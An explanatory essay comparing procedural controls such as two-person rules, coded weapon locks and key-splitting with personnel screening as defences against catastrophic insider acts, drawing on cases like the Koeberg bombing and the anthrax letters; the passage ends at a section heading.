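# Access Controls, Two-Person Rules and Personnel Screening in Preventing Catastrophic Insider Acts

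## What a catastrophic insider is, and the two ways to stop one

An insider is a person whose authorised access to a place, material or system lets them do harm, whether from malice, recruitment, coercion or bad judgement. In most workplaces, the worst an insider can do is steal, defraud or leak. But people who handle nuclear weapons, run reactors, grow dangerous pathogens or fly airliners could kill many people in a single act. Companies that build advanced AI now face a version of the same problem with their own staff.

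Employers have two broad ways of guarding against this. A procedural control is a rule or device that limits what people can do regardless of who they are, such as a lock that needs two keys, a badge that opens only some doors, or a bag search at the gate. Screening means judging the person, through checks before the employer grants access and monitoring afterwards. Monitoring happens daily alongside the locks and searches, but it counts as screening because it ends in a judgement about whether someone is fit to be there, as when a supervisor reports that a colleague has started drinking heavily. An alarm that sounds whenever anyone opens the vault at night is a procedural control because it applies to everyone.

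Specialists do not agree on who counts as an insider. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), a survey of the problem in nuclear command systems, cites a research team that collected 42 definitions, four of which include former employees. Definitions differ on intent. One standard text on computer security covers only people who deliberately misuse their access, while the US National Insider Threat Task Force includes those who do harm "unwittingly". The broader definition is more useful for catastrophes, because an escaped pathogen spreads the same way whether someone released it deliberately or by accident.

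### Koeberg, 1982

In December 1982, Koeberg, north of Cape Town, was about to become Africa's first working nuclear power station. On the 18th and 19th, four mines planted by Rodney Wilkinson, who worked on the site, exploded there, including one on the head of each of its two reactors.

Wilkinson was a former national fencing champion with anti-nuclear views. According to *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (van Wyk, 2015), a contractor hired him as a draughtsman in 1978 without a background check, which would have revealed those views and his desertion from the army. He got a copy of the building plans and took it to Zimbabwe, to the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement then fighting South Africa's white-minority government. The ANC vetted him and then asked him to carry out the attack himself, so he went home and got a second job at Koeberg.

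Decades later Wilkinson told his story to Carrim, in *MK Special Operations Unit Project*, and warned that his memory might have distorted it. By his account, guards searched him perhaps once in six months. The colour-coded badges did work once, when a guard caught him in an area his badge did not cover, with alcohol in his bag. But the man in charge at the guardhouse knew him from the squash club and let the violation go. Wilkinson got home late that evening and went on working at the plant.

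The managers may even have expected an attack. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, reported with some incredulity a senior executive's claim that the plant had foreseen an ANC attack and identified 16 December as the likely date. If so, the forecast was off by two days and did not help, because managers still did not know who would attack. The minister responsible said about 5,000 people were on the construction site, 4,400 of them working on the second reactor's containment building, which the plant did not class as a controlled area.

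Nobody died. Van Wyk says the attack caused up to 500 million rand in damage and delayed the plant by 18 months. Fuel had been on the site for months, but out of reach of the bombs. Wilkinson told the Daily Maverick, another South African paper, that the attack had to be a political statement and had to come "safely before the startup". The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which gave him amnesty in 1999, accepted that he had acted on ANC orders and for political reasons, according to the Truth Commission Special Report. So the bomber's own restraint, which no manager could have counted on, was part of what spared Cape Town something much worse.

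Koeberg was a case of sabotage, and the record on theft is even more one-sided. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, found that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone removed bulk material without anyone noticing the loss. Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders were responsible there too, which is reasonable but unconfirmed. The finding gives the share of thefts that involve insiders, which is close to all of them, but not the share of insiders who steal, which must be tiny. Much of the dispute between the two approaches is about that second number.

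### Four kinds of insider

The malicious insider means to do serious harm and acts on their own account. Some already have a plan when they are hired, while others form one on the job, out of a grievance or a new conviction. Schouten reports a view among researchers that the second group is larger. If that is right, most malicious insiders have no plan to detect when they are hired, and monitoring matters more than the first interview.

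A recruited insider acts for somebody outside. Schouten borrows a scheme from the terrorism researchers Hegghammer and Dæhli in which a group may plant one of its members in the organisation, approach an employee who already works there, or be approached by an employee. The scheme's fourth route is the employee who turns to terrorism alone. Wilkinson does not fit neatly, because he took the plans to the ANC expecting someone more experienced to use them and was given the job himself. Before then, his opinions and the stolen plans were about the most that a vetting officer could have found.

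Even a trustworthy employee can be coerced. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves forced two managers to help by kidnapping their families. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that no background check or monitoring can stop people from acting to protect their families. These measures probably can't predict such acts, but an alert colleague might still notice that something was badly wrong.

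The last group is people who do something dangerous without wanting to cause mass harm. Schouten's list of disgruntled and idiosyncratic insiders includes employees who want to prove that security is weak, show off their skill, or run unauthorised experiments. Some only want to send management a message. Bunn and Sagan interpret many acts of sabotage at reactors this way, including the apparent tampering with an emergency diesel generator at the San Onofre plant in California in 2012. Thieves can belong to this group too. Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of many years at the Luch plant in Podolsk, Russia, stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium in 1992. A check for hatred or extremism would have passed him, because he wanted a new stove and refrigerator, according to Camp and Williams in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*.

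One person can fit more than one of these kinds. Schouten describes Bruce Ivins, a US Army anthrax researcher, as the believed sender of the letters that killed five people in 2001. His possible motives include professional standing, money and a wish to draw attention to the threat of biological attack. That last motive would make him both a misguided insider and a murderer.

### What "catastrophic" adds

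Schouten starts from the usual formula, in which risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. For nuclear weapons, he grants for the sake of argument that the probability is low, but still calls the risk high because the consequences would be so large. Very large consequences also change two other things.

The first is that an organisation may not get a second chance. Bunn and Sagan note that casinos and diamond mines assume some employees are thieves and accept steady small losses. These businesses can learn which rules work by watching those losses rise and fall. An organisation whose first failure could destroy a city has to get its rules right without that feedback.

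The second is statistical. If a site has run for thirty years without an insider disaster, then at the usual 95 per cent confidence level its record rules out only a yearly chance above about one in ten. Pooling the records of a hundred such sites lowers that ceiling to roughly one in a thousand per site per year, which would still allow a disaster at one of them every ten years on average. Managers cannot tell from such records whether a new rule has halved the danger or done nothing.

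Near misses and lesser crimes should help fill the gap, but few are public. The fullest collection for nuclear and radiological sites, from King's College London and Los Alamos National Laboratory, has seven cases, including Koeberg. Camp and Williams analysed all seven and found that money was a motive in five, two of the insiders were on temporary contracts, and most used the access their daily work gave them. Seven cases can suggest what to look for, but they are too few to estimate a rate. Organisations also do not pool what they know. Bunn and Sagan observed in 2014 that the nuclear industry routinely shared reports of safety incidents across borders but had nothing comparable for security.

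Researchers therefore borrow evidence from other settings. Camp and Williams compared the seven cases with ten spies, and Bunn and Sagan drew on bodyguards, banks, casinos and drug manufacturers. Both sets of evidence are biased towards people who wanted money or secrets. Schouten cites a 1990 RAND Corporation study of 62 insider crimes in other industries, in which money motivated 68 per cent of those who acted alone and 92 per cent of those who conspired with other insiders. Someone who wants to destroy a reactor may behave quite differently from someone who wants to rob a vault, and may worry much less about getting caught.

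### The risk as a chain

A chain of four quantities makes the problem easier to handle when events are too few to count:

risk per year = N × p × s × D

Here N is the number of people with access, p the chance that any one of them turns in a given year (under duress included), s the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage if it does. In an invented example, a site gives access to 1,000 people, each has a one in 100,000 chance of turning in a given year, and half of all attempts succeed. The chance of a disaster is then one in 200 each year. Halving N, p or s would halve that chance. The argument between the two approaches is about which quantity an employer can reduce, how far, and what it would have to give up to do so.

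| Link | What acts on it | Type of control | Koeberg in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access (N) | Fewer passes; least privilege, meaning only the access the job needs, for only as long as it needs it | Procedural | About 5,000 people on site |
| Chance that one turns (p) | Checks before hiring, monitoring afterwards | Screening | No vetting at either hiring |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | Searches, alarms, two-person rules | Procedural | Guards seldom searched the bomber |
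| Damage done (D) | Smaller stocks, separate storage, automatic shutdown | Procedural | Fuel on site, out of the bombs' reach |

Screening usually changes the mix of people but not their number, N, because an employer that rejects one applicant still has a post to fill and hires another.

The third link itself consists of several steps. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a series of steps from intent to release, all of which the attacker must complete. It assumes there are many weak actors and a few powerful ones, and that more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step. When there are many steps, any attack that does happen probably comes from one of the powerful actors. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source because there are so many more of them.

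Their model is about biological attackers in general, but it suggests why access matters. An outsider who faces ten steps, with an 80 per cent chance of success at each, gets through all ten about 11 per cent of the time. If a job at the site takes care of seven of those steps, the chance rises to 51 per cent with no gain in skill. Wilkinson did not need to be good at breaking in. Procedural controls work in large part by putting steps back in front of people who are already inside.

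Multiplying the four quantities is a simplification. An exact version would add up the risk person by person, since a reactor operator and a canteen worker differ in what they could damage and how easily. The quantities can also affect one another. Screening that catches careless plotters and misses careful ones lowers p but raises s among those who remain. The formula also assumes that insiders act alone. Collusion, in which two or more insiders work together, can defeat a control that would have stopped any one of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) uses the word more widely, to include an insider who works with an outsider, as Wilkinson did.

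People who work on the problem disagree about where to focus. Some would limit what any one person can do, through two-person rules and narrow access, because intentions are hard to read. Others would check the people themselves, through reliability schemes like those the US military runs for its nuclear units, because someone who knows the rules well can find a way round them. A third group wants both, an approach engineers call defence in depth, but has to explain why the layers would not all fail at once.

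## The case for limiting what any one person can do

Employers who rely on procedure do not have to work out who is dangerous. If a vault opens only when two keyholders turn their keys, a thief who holds one key cannot open it alone. Neither can a keyholder whose family has been kidnapped, so the gang would have to kidnap a second family, as the Northern Bank thieves did. An employee who wants to prove that security is weak has to persuade a colleague to help, and one who comes to the wrong vault by mistake has a colleague there who can point it out. Screening would have to look for something different in each of these people.

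Procedure is also easier to test than screening. Bunn and Sagan report that a maker of radiation detectors for site exits once gave a security expert from the Livermore weapons laboratory a sample it was confident its machine would catch. He carried it through undetected three times out of five. Five trials were enough to expose the weakness, but an employer cannot test its vetting in the same way by staging betrayals. Testing a whole security system is harder, because guards who expect a test behave differently. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the security contractor told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target.

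Limits that apply to everyone also avoid singling out any group as suspect. In 1984, after the Indian army had attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of her compound. She refused because she thought she could not claim to be secular while removing one community from her own house. Two of her Sikh guards shot her that October. A limit on what any guard could do near her would have applied regardless of religion, though it would have had to stop two men acting together.

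### From forgetful customers to determined thieves

The argument comes partly from the study of accidents. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) describes two ways of thinking about mistakes in hospitals and other risky workplaces: a "person approach", which blames individuals for forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness, and a "system approach", which looks at the conditions people work in and builds defences to prevent errors or limit the damage. After an accident, someone taking the system approach asks how the defences failed before asking who blundered.

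Nolan (2000) points out in *System changes to improve patient safety* that cash machine customers are more likely to leave their card behind if the machine returns it after giving out the money, because they came for the money. A bank could warn customers to be careful, but fewer would forget their card if it came out first. The National Academies' *Why Do Errors Happen?* applies the same reasoning to medicine, arguing that blaming one person leaves the other causes in place, so the same error is likely to recur.

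But Reason was writing about doctors and nurses who wanted their patients to live, and cash machine customers want to keep their cards. An insider who means harm will study the defences and look for gaps. Bunn and Sagan think nuclear managers often miss this because many of them trained in safety engineering, which deals with hazards such as earthquakes and broken pumps rather than deliberate attacks. They may assume that a system that passed its assessment will keep working.

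Criminologists had already extended the idea to people who do harm on purpose. Ronald Clarke, who worked at the British Home Office, developed situational crime prevention, which asks what makes a particular crime easy and how to make it harder, riskier or less rewarding. Before then, crime policy had mostly tried to identify likely offenders and change them.

Some of Clarke's best-known evidence concerns suicide. Between 1963 and 1975, suppliers gradually removed carbon monoxide from household gas in England and Wales. Clarke and his colleague Pat Mayhew found that yearly suicides there fell from 5,714 to 3,693 over those years, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Nobody had identified the people at risk, and many of them evidently did not turn to another method.

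The standard objection is displacement, in which an offender who finds one door locked tries the next. For catastrophic acts, this is less of a worry within a single site, which may have only a few vaults or control rooms worth attacking, than between sites, because a recruiter can look for the one with the weakest rules. Controls that make a crime riskier, such as cameras and logs, deter thieves who fear prison but do little against someone who expects to die in the attempt. Controls that make it harder by physically stopping the act do not depend on fear of punishment.

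### A Minuteman launch, step by step

The best-known control of this kind is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in, or witness, a sensitive action. US Air Force crews who operate Minuteman nuclear missiles work under several versions of it at once. Two officers sit in an underground launch control centre, and a launch goes roughly like this:

1. A coded order arrives. The officers open a locked box of authentication codes, which crews called "cookies", and must agree that the order is genuine, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*.
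2. Each officer removes a padlock from a small red steel safe above the deputy commander's panel. Two launch keys are inside.
3. They strap themselves into their chairs and insert the keys. The commander calls out codes to verify the message and the deputy repeats them.
4. The crew enables the missile with a code. An Air Force code controller compares this to cocking a pistol in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.
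5. Both officers turn their keys at the same moment. The keyholes are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both. In the current system each officer must also operate a set of launch switches along with the key.
6. All this produces a single "launch vote". Another launch control centre, or an airborne command post, has to concur before the missile goes, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* explains.

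Each step guards against a different threat. Checking the message protects against a hoax and against an honest crew mishearing an order. The padlocks and the distance between the keys stop an officer acting alone. Even an officer with a gun would need to force a colleague to turn the other key. The outside vote protects against both officers in one capsule being mad, bribed or under threat.

These limits do not apply to the person who gives the order. The US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the crews check only that the order is authentic. Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him for it. Another drawback is that anyone whose agreement is required can refuse, which the military counts as a failure when the order is lawful and given in war.

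A two-person rule requires more than a second person in the room. An older order from the US Department of Energy, whose contractors assemble and dismantle US nuclear weapons, required both people to have technical knowledge of the task and to be in a position to detect a wrong or unauthorised action. The order, *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, also required both to belong to the department's Personnel Assurance Program, so the rule included screening. The department's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026) requires staff to follow approved written procedures for every operation, which gives the second person something to check the first person's actions against.

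### Coded locks on weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded device in or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone, even a crew with every key, from arming or launching it without the right code. In *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), the US Department of Defense treats PALs as one part of "use control", along with operating procedures, security and safety rules.

The people on the spot might conspire to defeat a two-person rule. A permissive action link (PAL) leaves the power to use the weapon with whoever holds the code, perhaps thousands of miles away. US missile submarines apply the same principle by keeping some launch keys in a safe whose combination nobody on board knows until it arrives with the launch order.

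The early PALs were little more than combination locks. Some used a five-number combination split between two people, who each knew half of it plus the middle number. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for all US nuclear weapons in Europe, where officials worried that a host country's forces might take control of them. Later types used codes of up to 12 digits and disabled the weapon after a series of wrong entries. According to the physicist Peter Zimmerman, one weapons designer said that bypassing a PAL should be extremely complex.

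This kind of lock can hold even when the insider is a government. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third largest nuclear arsenal on its territory but could not use it, because the weapons depended on codes and a command system that Russia controlled.

The US military resisted PALs for years, fearing that a malfunction could disable warheads in a crisis and that commanders would lose their independence. In 1981, just over half of US weapons still had only mechanical locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and missiles, was so worried about missing codes that it kept the Minuteman code at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denied this to a congressional committee. If Blair was right, the people the lock was meant to restrain had made it ineffective.

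PALs also do not stop someone from stealing a weapon for its plutonium, and they move the insider problem up to the people who generate, store and send the codes.

### Splitting a key among many hands

If a safe opens only when both of its two keyholders are present, one person's illness can keep it shut. Designers address this by giving keys to more people than are needed to open it. In an M-of-N scheme, N people each hold a share and any M of them can act together.

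In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a digital key, which is just a long number, among several holders. If the secret is 7, each holder gets one point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One holder alone can't work it out, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Requiring three holders takes a parabola, which three points determine, and requiring M holders takes a curve of degree M − 1. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

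The internet's root key is protected by an M-of-N scheme that depends on people as much as on mathematics. Computers look up website addresses in a shared directory, the Domain Name System, and use digital signatures to check that nobody has tampered with the answers. The chain of signatures starts from the root key, so a thief with a copy could forge the start of that chain. The key belongs to the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which brings people together to use it about four times a year.

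IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people from four roles for access to the machines that hold the key. An administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together, and two controllers then open the safes. The safes contain locked boxes with the material that activates the machine, and three of seven "crypto officers" must be present to open them. Each box needs the officer's own key and a guard key that the administrator holds. IANA does not appoint officers who are directly affiliated with itself or with the companies that run the root. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one keyholder describes much of the job as watching, including checking tamper-evident bags, seals and serial numbers.

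IANA designed these combinations so that the chance of finding a group willing to collaborate is less than one in a million, assuming that 5 per cent of the trusted people are dishonest. The effect of different rules is easy to calculate if each person has that 5 per cent chance independently of the others:

| Rule | Chance that enough holders are dishonest | Holders who must be absent before work stops |
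|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 5% | 1 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 1 |
| 2 of 7 | 4.4% | 6 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 5 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 3 |

Requiring two of seven keyholders is barely safer than trusting one person, because a plotter has six colleagues to choose from. Spare keyholders keep the system running, but each one makes a conspiracy easier. The three-of-seven rule for crypto officers gives a chance of about one in 270, far from one in a million, so IANA's figure must depend on the other roles. With one administrator, one witness and a pair of people for each controller's post, the chance that all the necessary people are dishonest falls to about one in 11 million. A larger pool of administrators and witnesses would raise it. IANA uses a five-of-seven rule, with a different set of people holding the shares, for rebuilding the key from its backups.

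The 5 per cent dishonesty rate is a planning assumption, and probably a pessimistic one. The assumption that people are dishonest independently of each other is more doubtful, since dishonest people may recruit one another. IANA also checks the employment, references, education and finances of everyone in a trusted role and repeats the checks at least every five years, even though its calculation already allows for one in 20 being dishonest.

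Two gaps remain. First, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020) allows departures from the normal procedure after a disaster, with management's consent and a written record. Second, all the witnesses watch the same machine, so if its software were faulty, seven honest people could follow every step and approve a bad result.

The software version of the two-person rule is multi-party authorisation, in which an action runs only after a set number of people approve it. Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider, lets customers require this before anyone can open a backup vault or take on a powerful administrative role. Each request has a time limit so that an old approval can't be used later.

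### Narrow access, compartments and counting

Two-person rules slow work down, so organisations keep them for a few dangerous actions. For other actions they rely on least privilege, which keeps each person's access narrow and temporary. In software, an engineer might get permission to repair one database for two hours. This reduces both the number of people who can reach something dangerous and the damage that can result if one of them acts in anger or has a password stolen.

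Bunn and Sagan describe how Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's own database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. His counterintelligence job required a good deal of access, but not that, and least privilege would have denied it. Least privilege is weakest against people like him, whose ordinary work requires dangerous access, just as a virologist who grows a pathogen for a living has to be able to reach it.

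Compartments limit the areas and information any one person can reach. Sharif Mobley, later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda, worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He had unescorted access, but not to the vital areas, and that limit remained in place even though his remarks about holy war apparently went unreported.

The drawback of compartments is that they also separate the people who might otherwise put the warning signs together. Bunn and Sagan list poor information-sharing among the reasons nobody acted on the warnings about Nidal Hasan, the US Army major who shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Compartments therefore make more sense for dangerous materials than for worries about colleagues.

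The people who enforce the limits need limits too. In one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts. IANA addresses this risk by separating duties. Nobody may hold more than one trusted role, and auditors may not take part in the multi-person control of the keys they audit.

Material accounting is meant to catch what gets past all this. It works like a stocktake. At intervals the operator measures what is there and compares it with the books:

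missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For sealed items such as fuel rods, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be exactly zero. For powders and liquids it never is, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes. A hypothetical plant that handles 1,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year and measures it to within half a per cent could have records off by 5 kilograms without any theft. The 1.5 kilograms that Leonid Smirnov stole from Podolsk would fall within that error. Accounting is also slow. It can show that material has gone missing since the last count, which helps police investigate a theft more than it helps guards stop one.

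Seals reduce the amount of measuring, because inspectors can count a container without opening it if its seal is intact and has the right serial number. However, Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal in common use, in which the testers defeated every type without leaving signs that the usual inspections would have caught. They needed about five minutes on average and materials from a hardware store. Some high-tech seals did worse than simple ones in the way people actually use them. Part of the weakness lies in the inspections, so better checking would help, and at least several outsiders check the root key's seals.

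Insiders also learn when security is weakest. At one Russian institute, Matthew Bunn saw an American and a Russian radiation detector in the corridor to a vault of weapons-grade material. Every Thursday, emissions from a building next door that made medical isotopes set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off that day and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Everyone who worked there knew that a theft was less likely to be detected on a Thursday.

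### What the IAEA advises

The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2008 guide defined an insider as someone with authorised access who performs or attempts a malicious act. Bunn and Sagan objected that this left out people with terrible judgement but no wish to kill. They mentioned Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania to show that security was poor and earn a reward.

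The current guide, revised in 2020, covers people with authorised access who could commit criminal or intentional unauthorised acts, or help others commit them. That would include Savchuk but not an operator who opens the wrong valve by accident, although a good two-person rule might stop both.

According to the IAEA, insiders have three advantages over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. Least privilege reduces access, and two-person rules limit authority, so that a manager cannot simply order a subordinate to look away. Knowledge is harder to restrict, because people who run a system have to understand it, and they keep that knowledge when they leave. The agency's guide combines preventive measures, which keep dangerous people out or reduce their opportunities, with protective ones, which detect, delay and respond to an act under way. It recommends both trustworthiness checks and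 limits on access.

Security planners have taken collusion less seriously than the threat of a lone insider. Bunn and Sagan cite a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries with weapons-usable material. Most of the experts rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none gave that rating to several insiders working together. Yet conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database, and in 1998 insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities conspired to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Bunn and Sagan recommend that sites appoint teams to work out how a small group of employees could steal the material, and then find affordable ways to prevent it.

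## The case for checking the people themselves

A two-person rule depends on the second person being honest, alert and willing to object. Locks can't provide those qualities, so an employer has to choose people who have them and notice when they fade. Even a modest improvement in the staff helps. IANA assumes a 5 per cent dishonesty rate in its safeguards for the internet's root key. If vetting halved that rate, the chance that two independent keyholders are both dishonest would fall from 0.25 per cent to about 0.06 per cent.

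People also design, guard and override the procedures. The badges at Koeberg worked, but a man at the guardhouse let a squash acquaintance go. If Bruce Blair was right, officers defeated the code on their own missiles by setting it to eight zeros. A site can add a rule to constrain the people who run its procedures, but someone has to run that rule too. The employer eventually has to trust somebody, and screening is a way of deciding whom.

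People who go on to do harm have often worried their colleagues first. Schouten cites a study by Keeney and colleagues, for the US Secret Service and a computer security centre, which found that managers or co-workers had noticed worrying behaviour in 97 per cent of 49 cases of insider computer sabotage. But the study started from known saboteurs, so it could not show how many other employees had behaved just as oddly and sabotaged nothing. An employer would need to know that before acting on the signs.

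Insider threats usually develop after hiring. *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (Lang, 2022) reports that of the more than 200 Americans convicted of spying since the Second World War, all but one, Ana Montes, seem to have taken their government jobs with no plan to betray anyone. The others probably deserved to pass their first check. At the time, holders of top secret clearances faced a new investigation only every five years, and some of the spies later said they had seen the gap as a chance to misbehave, planning to leave government before the next one. In a third of the cases in another espionage study, which Schouten cites, a good or bad event in the person's life triggered the spying within six to eight months. A check every five years would miss most of these episodes.

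### How the Personnel Reliability Program works

The US military has the best-known scheme for keeping watch on people after hiring them. The Personnel Reliability Program began during the Cold War for people who work with nuclear weapons, and the Department of Defense later extended it to chemical and biological weapons work. A missile officer or weapons guard goes through it roughly like this:

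1. The unit checks the person's security clearance and personnel file for signs of unreliability, such as repeated disciplinary trouble.
2. Medical staff review the health record, including any psychological treatment, and tell the certifying official about anything that could affect judgement.
3. The certifying official, usually a commander, interviews the person.
4. If satisfied, the official certifies the person for nuclear duty.
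5. Supervisors, medical staff and colleagues keep watching. They must report changes in behaviour, and certified people must report their own problems, such as a new prescription or a family crisis.
6. The official can remove someone for a few days, while they take strong painkillers, for example, or permanently. Drug use, heavy drinking, negligence and psychological problems are typical grounds for permanent removal.

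The department's policy is that removal is not a punishment and does not reflect badly on someone's fitness for other jobs. This matters because the scheme depends on people admitting things about themselves, and they will admit less if they could lose their careers for it. The policy offers only limited reassurance, since the services have sometimes punished people for the same conduct that disqualified them.

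Schouten calls such programmes "imperfect solutions" and cites Abrams's 1991 study of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which then housed 1,700 nuclear weapons. About 5,000 service members worked there, and the programme had certified just over a fifth of them as reliable. In a single year, certified people were involved in a suicide, a murder-suicide and two murders, or roughly four violent cases per thousand certified people. But none of the cases involved a nuclear weapon, and one year at one base is a small sample. The programme's successes are also harder to see than its failures, because nobody can know what someone removed for drinking would have done if he had stayed.

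After several damaging insider cases, President Obama ordered every executive agency to set up an insider threat programme. Schouten thinks this probably led to the intervention that stopped Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant, from carrying out a planned act of mass violence. Prosecutors alleged that Hasson had used his work computers to plan it.

Screening also weakens when an employer is short of people. Schouten lists low certification rates and a shrinking pool of qualified workers among the US nuclear forces' problems, and worries that commanders will respond by lowering the standard. Similarly, Nidal Hasan's poor work and extremist views were well known before the Fort Hood shooting, but the Army promoted him and sent him there because it was short of psychiatrists.

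The US Energy Department's counterpart, the Human Reliability Program, covers staff who work with nuclear explosives or large amounts of weapons-grade material. In 2004 it replaced two older schemes, including the Personnel Assurance Program, which governed who could serve in a two-person team. A supervisor, a doctor, a manager and a security official review every member each year, and members must also take random drug and alcohol tests. Most of them work for contractors and go home at night, so the department cannot rely on a commander who sees them off duty, as the military often can.

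### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice concluded in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) that Bruce Ivins did it alone. Ivins was a senior microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where he had worked since 1980.

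Investigators spent more than five years without a firm suspect. By 2007, new genetic tests had led them to a single flask of spores that Ivins had prepared and kept. They then ruled out everyone else who could have had access to it. They thought he had a motive because the attacks revived the anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on for two decades, which had been close to failing. The letters were mailed from a box in Princeton, outside an office building that housed a sorority he had been obsessed with since college. He said he used to drive three hours or more to look at the sorority's houses and had burgled two of them.

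Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested this evidence. He had denied driving to Princeton, and he told a friend that being treated as a suspect had left him "crushed", PBS reported. An independent panel of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to prove he was responsible, according to Physics Today's *Scientific evidence insufficient against Ivins in anthrax case, says independent review panel* (2011). The rest of the evidence is circumstantial. It gives good reason to suspect Ivins, but does not fully support the Department of Justice's unqualified statement that he was the mailer.

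The investigators had also been wrong before. In 2002 their interest in Steven Hatfill, another former researcher at the institute, became widely known. Several people had reported their suspicions of him to the FBI, and he had filled prescriptions for an antibiotic used against anthrax, though an infection explained them. Investigators cleared him when they found that he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. The access limit applied to everyone, so it protected him even though others had misjudged his character.

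### What the records should have led to

In 2009 the chief judge of the federal court in Washington, Royce Lamberth, authorised a nine-member panel, mostly psychiatrists, to examine Ivins's mental health and draw lessons from it. Their report is useful as an audit of the screening, but it is not independent evidence of Ivins's guilt, because the panel accepted the FBI's conclusion that he sent the letters and its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had advised the FBI during the investigation.

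KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) quotes the panel's view that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented". Ivins had a long history of mental illness when the institute hired him. According to the panel, this would have barred him from a "secret" clearance, and therefore from access to anthrax, if anyone had known about it.

*Panel*, an Associated Press report on CBS News, describes how the system missed available warning signs about Ivins. He left his psychiatric history off his yearly medical forms, but he did name a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired, and he signed several waivers of his medical privacy. Background investigators never interviewed her or read her notes. The panel also blamed his colleagues, many of whom saw him deteriorate in his final months at work and did not report it. The signs included a black eye from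 a drunken fall.

Part of this is hindsight. The panel treated as significant the question marks Ivins had written beside some questions on a 1987 form. The blog emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011) is hostile to the panel, but concedes that the marks should have drawn attention at the time. It is harder to say what an ordinary investigator would have done about them, with thousands of forms to read and before any murders had happened.

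The claim that losing a clearance would have kept him away from anthrax is also open to doubt. WUSF (2008) reported one interviewee's account that the institute introduced locks, armed guards and a clearance requirement for everyone only after the letters. If so, he might have kept his access even if he had failed a clearance check in 2000. The panel insisted that failing a check would have ended his access both before and after 2001, which is hard to reconcile with the interviewee's account.

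The opinion of Ivins's own psychiatrist is more awkward for advocates of screening. Lake (2012), a blogger who follows the case, reproduced most of the panel's numbered findings. According to one of them, the psychiatrist who treated Ivins from 2000 to 2008 recommended committing him to hospital against his will, as a danger to himself and others, and even then maintained that he should have full access to agents such as anthrax. An investigator who had phoned the psychiatrist might have been reassured. The panel recommended that employers treat the opinion of an employee's own clinician as important but not decisive, and that doctors with no connection to the employee judge fitness for duty.

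The panel argued that the Army should have followed up on the information it already had. This claim is more modest and more convincing than one about how to recognise the next attacker, which the panel did not make. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believes that a bioterrorist profile exists.

Screeners had further chances to flag Ivins after the 2001 anthrax letters. In December 2001, he found what looked like an anthrax leak outside the containment area, cleaned the affected office with bleach and told nobody. He ran more private tests the following April. *Anthrax Leaks Blamed on Lax Safety Habits*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the sworn statement to the Army in which he admitted this. He said he kept no records because he feared someone might obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act. In September 2004, the Army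 granted him a security clearance. He kept his access to the strain of anthrax used in the letters until November 2007, when the FBI searched his house.

### Alone at night

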